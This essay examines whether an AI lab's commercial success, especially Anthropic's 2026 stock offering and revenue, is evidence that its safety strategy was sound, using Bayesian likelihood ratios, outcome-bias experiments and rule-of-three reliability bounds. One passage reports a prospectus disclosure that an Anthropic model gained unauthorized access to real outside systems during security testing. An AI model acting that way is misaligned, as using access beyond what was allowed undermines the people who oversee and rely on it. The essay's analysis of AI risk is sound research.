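# Can commercial success show that an AI lab's safety strategy was correct?

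## The claim that success vindicates a safety strategy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock offering on record. Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Associated Press, 2026), though the value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had founded Anthropic five years earlier, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking the dangers of AI seriously enough. Nine days after the offering, the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the company had sought "to show that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially".

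Anthropic's commercial success is fairly easy to check. Its prospectus, the document a US company files before it sells shares, reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO*). Profit is harder to assess. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The loss from operations was $693 million, and the company made an operating profit in the April-to-June quarter.

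OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Revenue for 2026 is harder to compare because the two companies count it differently. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $50 billion in October, or about $70 billion using a method similar to Anthropic's.

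Revenue, profit, market share and market value measure commercial success. Public approval is separate, and a company can have a lot of one and little of the other. Both tempt people to conclude that a company that promised to be careful and then did well must have been right about safety.

### What a safety strategy is supposed to prevent

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. They are unusual businesses because some of the people who run them think the product could do enormous harm. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", an unusual statement in a document meant to sell shares.

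The fears take several forms. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts with the possibility that a system much more competent than human experts could pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. Its makers might not notice in time, just as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. A system could also make an innocent mistake in a very high-stakes situation. Rapid progress could upset economies and the balance of power between countries, and push companies or governments into a race to deploy systems that aren't yet trustworthy. People could also misuse AI deliberately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. A chatbot that invents a refund policy has also failed, but the company can apologise and fix it. Catastrophe in this debate means harm on the scale of mass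 death or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

A lab's safety strategy is its plan for avoiding severe harm, which covers what it builds, how fast, with which safeguards, and when it would stop. Anthropic's plan starts from the view that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers need such systems to study them. The company therefore builds the kind of system it worries about, and the rest of its plan is meant to keep that from causing the harm it wants to avoid. The company says it had Mythos, its most powerful class of models, in February 2026 and held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. It also gave an outside body of trustees with no financial stake the power to elect a majority of its board, as described on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

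The part of Anthropic's strategy about stopping development has changed. In 2023 the company planned to commit publicly to developing models past a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the latest version of the policy drops the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI held this against the company while Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility. So anyone who credits the revenue to "the strategy" has to specify which version they mean.

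### Three claims in one

Someone who says that a lab's strategy "was correct" could mean any of these:

- (A) Careful development is compatible with selling a product.
- (B) The lab's success has made other labs safer.
- (C) The strategy keeps the chance of catastrophe low.

They need different evidence, and the first two can be true while C is false.

Hypothesis A was in doubt a few years ago. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) admits to having been slow to take the company seriously as a business, because OpenAI already seemed more interested in avoiding catastrophe than in shipping a product, and Anthropic was a breakaway group that seemed even more cautious and less commercial. The sixteen billion dollars Anthropic took in over half a year removes the doubt about whether it could sell, but does not show that the company is careful, which its critics dispute.

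The better evidence that a lab can be cautious and still succeed commercially is restraint that cost it money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports nine such decisions that Amodei listed in October 2026. By Amodei's account, holding Mythos back probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. Rivals also sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Mowshowitz, who is frequently exasperated with the company, accepts that the listed decisions came at substantial cost, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left it little choice. It therefore seems that a lab can pay for some caution and still multiply its revenue about thirteenfold in a year. But without knowing how much caution is enough, nobody can say whether a lab could pay for that much and still grow as fast.

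Hypothesis B is about other companies. Amodei calls the idea a "race to the top": by showing that responsible development is possible, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He adds that this works far better if the company doing it is at the frontier, which is how commercial success becomes part of the safety plan and not just a happy result of it. Some critics grant a fair amount of this. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay published ten days after the debut, accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 still calls the strategy deeply flawed. There is no contradiction in that, because making rivals somewhat safer is compatible with running an unacceptable risk oneself. (B is also contestable on its own terms. *Two Anthropics*,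 an analysis updated in August 2026, raises the possibility that rival labs adopted similar safety frameworks because they faced the same regulatory pressure.)

The remaining claim, C, is that the strategy was sound, meaning that it kept the chance of catastrophe acceptably low given what people could know at the time, whatever happened afterwards. This claim matters most to anyone who takes the catastrophes seriously. On the day of the debut, Amodei compared AI progress to a car that can suddenly do 200 miles an hour, and said the company had in effect chosen to drive at 90 and use the time to learn how to do that safely. Driving at 90 may be safe, depending on the road, but the company's commercial success is no evidence that it is.

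### Who claims what

The labs themselves mostly claim A and B. The spokesperson claimed A in the sentence about building carefully and succeeding commercially, then B in expressing the hope of getting AI companies to compete on safety. Neither is a claim that the danger is low, and a company whose prospectus warns of existential risk would have trouble making that claim.

Amodei has come closer to C elsewhere. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares under his pen name, quotes a September interview in which Amodei said the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high". In the quoted remark, Amodei judges the size of the risk but does not base that judgment on the company's sales.

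Commentators tend to slide from commercial success to safety, more through loose wording than through explicit argument. A published summary of an essay by Forehand, *Anthropic's $96.5B Valuation Validates Safety-First AI Approach, But Scaling Challenges Remain* (the figure is presumably a slip for $965 billion), says the valuation "validates the company's bet" that developers can build powerful AI without sacrificing principles of safety and trustworthiness. Read strictly, this is only A, and the summary adds that the real challenge of keeping to those principles lies ahead. But many readers will take "validates safety-first AI approach" to mean that the approach makes AI safe. They will then have moved from a fact about what investors will pay to a belief about the probability of disaster, without any argument for that step.

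### The argument in four premises

An argument can be built, though, and it deserves a fair statement. To get from a lab's success to C, someone has to hold roughly the following:

1. Buyers, investors or the public can perceive how safe a lab is.
2. They reward labs for being safe.
3. An unsound strategy would have shown itself by now.
4. Nothing else explains the lab's success as well.

Together, the first two assumptions make a purchase count as evidence of safety. The third extends that evidence from the models people have used so far to catastrophes that have not happened. The fourth rules out the possibility that the lab would have grown rich whatever its safety strategy. All four have to be at least approximately true, and there is some reason to believe each of them.

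Statements by Anthropic's leaders support the idea that customers notice safety and pay for it. Dario Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability," and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told WIRED that "no one says 'we want a less safe product'". Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a digest of the WIRED interview, likens the company's public reports on its models' limits and on jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards) to a carmaker's crash-test results. This is plausible for everyday reliability, since a bank can find out whether a model makes up figures. The comparison gets weaker as the harm gets larger, because crash tests inform buyers only when somebody actually crashes the cars. According to the prospectus, 5% to 7% of recent revenue also came from customers whom Anthropic later found to be breaking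 its usage policies or commercial terms, and who were probably not paying for strict rules.

Anthropic's own 2023 statement conflicts with the premise that an unsound strategy would have shown itself by now. It sets out a range of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are already largely sufficient and catastrophe is unlikely. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a big scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic notes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, we would expect to see several good years in either case.

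At least one investor seems to agree that the test is still to come. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large backer of Anthropic, told The Economist that the lab's focus on safety will pay off when models one day go off the rails, adding, "We just haven't had the 'oh shit' moment yet." Mhatre meant this as praise, but it is a forecast from someone with a financial stake in the strategy, and it doesn't show that the strategy has worked. The prospectus also disclosed incidents in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. People can reasonably disagree about whether those were early signs of an unsound strategy or ordinary faults that the company caught.

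Anthropic's success has other obvious explanations. Models it had released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, which Lorica takes to mean that customers move quickly to the newest models. This suggests they are buying capability. Lorica also notes that software developers, among the company's keenest customers, have adopted AI in general with unusual enthusiasm, and that 48% of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Safety may well have helped too, particularly with large, cautious firms, but a lab with very good coding models and three of the world's biggest distributors would probably have done well without it.

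### An argument that fits every successful lab

None of the four premises is specific to Anthropic, so the argument should apply to any lab that does well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, so the argument would have favoured OpenAI's strategy, even though Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety. In 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation, and anyone who judged strategies by valuation would have had to favour Anthropic's instead. Yet that could probably have happened without any change in either lab's chance of causing a catastrophe. SpaceX, which builds rockets as well as AI models, went public in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion, almost exactly what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. Hardly anyone would treat that as evidence about the safety of SpaceX's AI, because the rocket business is an obvious alternative explanation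 for the valuation.

A defender could reply that several quite different strategies might all be sound. That would be true in Anthropic's optimistic scenarios, where catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever any lab does. But then the careful lab's strategy would deserve little credit for the outcome, since a careless one would have done about as well. In the harder scenarios, the choice of strategy matters a great deal, and a lab with a badly mistaken one could keep selling its models for years before anybody found out.

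## When success counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, because pavements are wet more often after rain than at other times. But if a cleaning truck hoses down the street every morning, a wet pavement is hardly evidence of rain. Similarly, whether a lab's success is evidence that its strategy was sound depends on how often labs with unsound strategies do just as well, as well as on how likely success is with a sound one.

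Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of belief. It is simplest in the form that Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give for odds, where odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability (so 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4):

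new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

An admirer and a critic of a lab may start from very different odds, but if they agree on the likelihood ratio for a piece of news, that news should multiply both their odds by the same number.

### One success, three ratios

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Someone who thinks a lab's strategy is equally likely to be sound or unsound starts with odds of 1. Suppose the lab has a 0.30 chance of great commercial success if its strategy is sound, and a 0.25 chance if it is unsound. If the lab succeeds, the odds are multiplied by 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, so belief in a sound strategy rises from 50% to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

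If caution instead slows a lab down, the two numbers are swapped. The ratio becomes 0.83 and belief falls to about 45%, so the lab's success is weak evidence against its strategy.

Hypothesis A, that careful development is compatible with selling a product, does much better out of the same event. If A is true, a careful lab might again have a 0.30 chance of success. If A is false, careful labs hardly ever succeed, perhaps 0.03 of the time. That makes the ratio 10, and belief in A goes from 50% to about 91%. Other starting points give the following results:

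| Belief before the success | Strategy is sound (ratio 1.2) | Strategy is sound, if caution costs speed (ratio 0.83) | Careful development can sell (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 8% | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 91% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% | 99% |

Kass and Raftery reproduce Harold Jeffreys's verbal scale, on which a ratio below about 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention" and strong evidence begins at 10. Their own scale is slightly stricter and calls a ratio of 10 only "positive". A ratio of 1.2 is not worth more than a bare mention on either scale. They also cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should settle a criminal trial only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. It's hard to see why anyone would accept much lower odds before concluding from revenue alone that a lab has the risk of mass death under control.

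Nobody knows whether the real ratio for soundness is above or below 1. Caution can help sales by building trust and preventing embarrassing failures, but it can also hurt them. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the core of the company's business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. On this reading, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If that claim is true, a lab that held back because it judged the step too dangerous would probably fail commercially, however good its judgment was. Evidence from other industries on whether careful firms outperform risk-takers might somewhat narrow the range of plausible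 ratios.

A huge success isn't strong evidence for a safety strategy just because it was unlikely. Growth as fast as Anthropic's is very unlikely for any company, but suppose the chance was 3 in 1,000 with a sound strategy and 2.5 in 1,000 with an unsound one. The growth would be only 1.2 times as likely with a sound strategy, so it would be weak evidence that the strategy was sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that the absolute size of the two probabilities is irrelevant to the strength of the evidence.

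Counting the success several times doesn't help either. It would take thirteen independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.2, to reach a respectable combined ratio of over 10, and revenue, market share and market value are far from independent. Investors paid a lot for Anthropic's shares largely because its revenue had grown so fast, so someone who has already taken the revenue into account should change their mind very little on hearing the share price.

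The 91% for hypothesis A also assumes that the lab is careful. A careless lab's success would be no evidence about what careful labs can do. Suppose someone gives even odds on whether the lab is careful, and thinks a careless lab has a 0.30 chance of success whether or not A is true. If A is false, the chance of success is then the average of 0.03 and 0.30, which is 0.165. The ratio drops from 10 to about 1.8, and belief in A reaches only about 65%. Without evidence of costly restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, sales figures would therefore support A only weakly.

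### Many ways to be unsound

"The strategy is unsound" covers both labs that ignore safety altogether and labs that work hard on it but have made one terrible mistake, so it isn't a precise hypothesis like "this coin lands heads 65% of the time". Some statisticians, known as likelihoodists, refuse to assign a likelihood to such a mixed hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because the likelihood depends on how much weight each possibility gets, and they consider such weights too subjective. Bayesians accept the subjectivity and take a weighted average.

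To break down that average, suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a lab's strategy is sound and divides the other 50% equally between two ways of being unsound. A crudely reckless lab releases models that misbehave in front of customers, and has a 0.05 chance of success. A quietly mistaken lab makes models that behave very well in everyday use, but has no adequate protection against a rare catastrophe. Its chance of success is 0.30, the same as a sound lab's.

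After the success, belief in a sound strategy rises from 50% to about 63%, belief in the quietly mistaken strategy rises from 25% to about 32%, and belief in crude recklessness falls from 25% to about 5%. The odds between the sound strategy and the quietly mistaken one are still 2 to 1. Anyone who had already ruled out crude recklessness, by using the products or reading the lab's published tests, would therefore have learned nothing from the success about whether the strategy was sound.

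Likelihood ratios are also easy to inflate once the result is known. The essay *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) argues that anyone who searches long enough for a hypothesis that fits the data impressively can easily find one. After Anthropic's offering, for instance, a commentator might propose that markets reward precisely Anthropic's blend of caution and ambition. Anthropic's success would have been almost certain under that theory, so the likelihood ratio is high. But if OpenAI had stayed ahead in valuation, a matching theory about OpenAI would have fit equally well. A Bayesian can correctly reply that a hypothesis tailored to the result deserves very low prior odds, but people who think of a theory after seeing the result seldom remember to assign them. Hypothesis A is less vulnerable to this problem because observers such as Hobart were doubting it before most of the revenue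 arrived.

### Revenue and the quality of the product

A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, though it doesn't cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. If the barometer is broken and the mercury stays up, the storm is just as likely. In the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's terms, the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm.

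The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through one of Reichenbach's own examples with numbers. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre company usually eat together, and 10% of the time the food is bad. Each actor has an 80% chance of being ill if the food is bad and a 10% chance otherwise, so each is ill 17% of the time overall. Learning that the leading lady is ill raises the chance that the leading man is ill to about 43%. But if we already know the food was bad, his chance of being ill is 80% whether or not she is ill.

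Something similar may well happen with AI labs. Good researchers make models more capable, which brings in revenue, and they may also do better safety work. A well-behaved model may also be a better product. Either way, we would expect richer labs to be somewhat safer on average, so revenue would be some evidence of safety to someone who knew nothing else about the lab. But if revenue depends on safety only through the quality of the product, someone who already knows how good the product is learns nothing more about safety from the revenue.

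The ratio of 1.2 could have come about this way. Suppose a lab builds an excellent product with probability 0.50 if its strategy is sound and 0.375 if it is unsound, and that an excellent product succeeds half the time and a lesser one a tenth of the time. The chances of success are then 0.30 and 0.25, as before. But once an observer knows that the product is excellent, the chance of success is 0.50 with either kind of strategy, so the ratio for revenue is 1. The product's excellence is mild evidence of soundness, with a ratio of 1.33, which raises belief in soundness from 50% to 57%. Revenue alone raised it to 55%, slightly less, because revenue is only an indirect sign of quality. Outsiders can test AI models directly, so they don't have to rely on revenue.

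The screening is unlikely to be perfect in practice, because it requires fairly detailed knowledge of the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a coarser description of a common cause will not generally screen off its effects from one another. Someone who knows only that a model is good at coding might still infer from its revenue that large firms find it reliable enough to keep paying for it. Safety may also raise revenue without changing the product. If cautious customers choose a lab for its safety work, and would not have chosen an equally good model from a less careful lab, revenue is evidence of safety even to someone who knows the product well. The strength of that evidence depends on whether those customers can tell which lab is safer.

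### Good decisions and good outcomes

A lab's strategy was sound if it was a good decision at the time, and good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who wrote that a "decision is therefore a bet" and that people should judge it by the stakes and the odds. Edwards considered this point elementary and very familiar, and Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to test whether people outside his profession judge decisions this way.

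In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it, and his physician decided to go ahead. When the students read that the operation had succeeded, they rated the decision 0.85 on average. When they read elsewhere in the questionnaire that the man had died from the operation, they rated the same decision −0.05. Across seven pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias.

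The second experiment, with 41 people, tested one possible explanation, that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Participants' ratings of the arguments supported this for physicians' decisions about surgery, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, so the explanation is at best partial.

People may also suspect that a physician knew more than the description mentions. To avoid this problem, Baron and Hershey had 40 people judge gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected ratings even when he declined it. Participants rated the choice of the sure $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

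In the fourth experiment, 29 people predicted how competent physicians would be in future. The physicians had chosen treatments but not carried them out, so the results could not reflect their surgical skill. Among people who said that outcomes were irrelevant to competence, good outcomes still raised the predictions by an average of 3.4 points out of 100.

The fifth experiment is the closest to the question of trusting an AI lab, because it measured people's willingness to let somebody else decide for them. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 if the classmate drew a red card. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the known one. Switching is sensible after a black card, which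 suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, and less sensible after a red one. The classmate who drew black and lost therefore made a better decision than the one who drew red and won. Yet among the 29 students whose classmate won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among the 29 whose classmate lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

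Some of these samples are small, but the effect has been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The 44 people who said that outcomes should not count also showed the bias. (Most participants thought that outcomes should count, unlike Baron and Hershey's students.) Neither study had a group that rated the decision without hearing the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from success raising ratings and how much from failure lowering them. Only the first of these would make a rich lab's strategy look better than it was.

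Judging a safety strategy by revenue is a worse version of the same mistake. The man's survival was at least the purpose of the operation, and his death was the risk the physician had to weigh. Revenue is the outcome of a different decision, so using it to judge a safety strategy is like rating the decision to operate by how much money the hospital made that year.

### When observers know less than the decision-maker

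Outcomes can be evidence about a decision when observers don't know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey gave their participants all of that information, but real observers seldom have it. An observer who doesn't know what the physician knew can reasonably take a patient's death as a sign that the risk had looked higher than 8%. Baron and Hershey accept this. They think someone with no other information can reasonably suspect that a space shuttle accident resulted from a bad decision. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive others about what they knew.

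The two later argued that research on judging by outcomes had failed to show that the practice is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of inferring P from "if P then Q" and Q. Here, the argument would be that good decisions usually turn out well and this one turned out well, so it was probably good. The inference can be reasonable, but Bayes' rule also requires knowing how often bad decisions turn out well.

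Outsiders know less than AI labs. They haven't seen most of the internal tests or the unreleased models, and a company that is selling shares has some motive to present itself favourably. So they are entitled to learn from outcomes, provided that the outcome depends on the information they lack. Anthropic's leaders presumably had private knowledge of how capable their next models would be and how much businesses would pay for them, so the company's revenue is fair evidence that they understood their market better than the doubters did. Anything they privately know about the chance of losing control of a future model has much less effect on this year's sales. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about a lab's safety strategy from a serious accident than from its revenue. Unfortunately, people usually go back and examine a decision after an accident and, as Baron and Hershey remark, rarely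 set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

People can also learn unknown probabilities from outcomes, as when someone draws repeatedly from the unknown deck and gradually learns how many red cards are in it. This works only over a run of similar decisions. Labs do make similar decisions repeatedly, since they release models every few months, and the results are informative about failures common enough to show up. It is harder to tell from a run without failures how likely a rare catastrophe is.

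Outsiders also need to rely less on outcomes as they learn more about what a lab knew when it made its decisions. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. An evaluator who has read the internal test results knows much of what the decision-makers knew, and so has less reason to judge their decisions by the company's revenue.

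## What years without a catastrophe can show

No AI lab has yet caused mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Anyone who argues from a lab's success that its strategy was sound relies heavily on this record, because they assume an unsound strategy would have visibly failed by now. How strong the record is as evidence depends on how large the risk might have been. If a strategy carried a 50% risk of catastrophe every year, five years without one would be very surprising. If it carried a 1% risk, we would expect five years without a catastrophe, just as we would with a much safer strategy.

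### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

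p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95% confident that the death rate is below about 1%. This means that if the rate were any higher, 300 operations without a death would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

Six frontier labs operating for five years make 30 lab-years. If none of them has a catastrophe in that time, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/30, or 10% per lab per year (the exact figure is 9.5%). Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 lab-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years for the same six labs. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 lab-years, or 500 years.

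Even this assumes that the labs are equally risky, so that each lab's years without a catastrophe are evidence about the others. For a single lab judged only on its own five years, the exact bound is 45%.

If six labs each independently ran a 1% annual risk of catastrophe for thirty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 84%. At 0.1% a year, it would still be about one in six. So a record that rules out only annual risks above 10% leaves open most of the range that people disagree about.

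Five years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a lab's annual risk is 0.1% rather than 1%. The probability of five such years is 0.999^5 = 0.995 at the lower risk and 0.99^5 = 0.951 at the higher, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.05. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely would move from 50% to 51% in favour of the lower one. Reaching a ratio of 10 would take about 250 years without a catastrophe at one lab.

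| Annual risk per lab | Chance of five quiet years at one lab | Chance of thirty quiet lab-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 95% | 74% |
| 10% | 59% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% | about 1 in a billion |

An extremely dangerous strategy would probably have caused a catastrophe by now. But few critics think that the models of the past five years carried a 50% annual risk of one. They mostly worry about smaller risks, or about later models.

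### Testing software and cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI labs did. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But it is hard to show that software meets it.

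In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

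Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Programmers find the bugs that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running time.

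They also calculated what a clean record implies for someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000. By the same formula, a lab that has gone five years without a catastrophe would have an even chance of going five more, and a one-in-six chance of a catastrophe in the next year. That is probably much too pessimistic, because we know other things about AI labs, but then most of our confidence comes from those things rather than from the five years.

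The rule of three also applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock 2016), starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If the cars did cause deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

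Kalra and Paddock's figures show that safety is much easier to demonstrate for lesser harms. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without either would be enough to show that self-driving cars are no worse. A company could therefore have excellent evidence about crashes quite quickly, while still having almost none about deaths.

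### What a strong starting belief can do

A clean record supports a stronger conclusion if there are already good grounds for confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design goal. Many complete sets of prior beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least reassuring conclusion.

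Zhao and colleagues considered someone who starts out 90% confident that self-driving cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. This person would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Someone who starts out 10% confident would need 476 million.

We can apply the same formula to AI labs. Someone who starts out 90% confident that a lab's annual risk of catastrophe is at most 0.001% would need about 750 lab-years without a catastrophe to become 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%. Someone who starts out 10% confident would need about 5,200.

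With cars, the initial confidence might come from a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely and that engineers can check thoroughly on its own. With an AI lab, it would have to come from evidence about the models and safeguards. The years without a catastrophe can't be part of that evidence, because they would then be counted twice, and revenue is at best weak evidence that the models and safeguards are safe.

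The method also needs detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether a car should intervene to avoid danger. The software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. The paper shows that if a log doesn't distinguish the two, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI lab would have a similar problem if it counted refusing a harmless question and helping someone build a bomb as the same kind of failure.

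### Why AI is harder still

All these calculations assume that the record and the prediction concern the same system, but AI labs replace their leading models every few months. If we count only the record of a model that has been in use for half a year, the rule of three excludes only rates above six catastrophes a year, a limit too high to be useful.

The record of older models is surely some evidence that a new one is safe, but perhaps less than expected. Zhao and colleagues considered a car company that updates its software after 69 million miles without a death. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and no more are necessary. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version did. Even though the old miles suggest that the old version was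 safe, they can't remove the doubt about whether the new version is worse.

Changing only the conditions can also make past evidence of safety much weaker. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with the same software. Although the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provided only as much evidence as about 120 clean summer ones. A new AI model often changes both the system and the conditions, because people give more capable models harder tasks and more access to other systems.

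A defender might answer that a lab's methods stay much the same, so a series of safe models is evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument for software companies. If someone starts with no opinion about a method, and it succeeds all n times it is used, the expected probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A lab whose first ten models were all sound would have an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the eleventh would be sound too. Littlewood and Strigini think the assumptions behind the formula are probably optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way. We also don't know whether a lab's earlier models were sound, only that none has caused a catastrophe.

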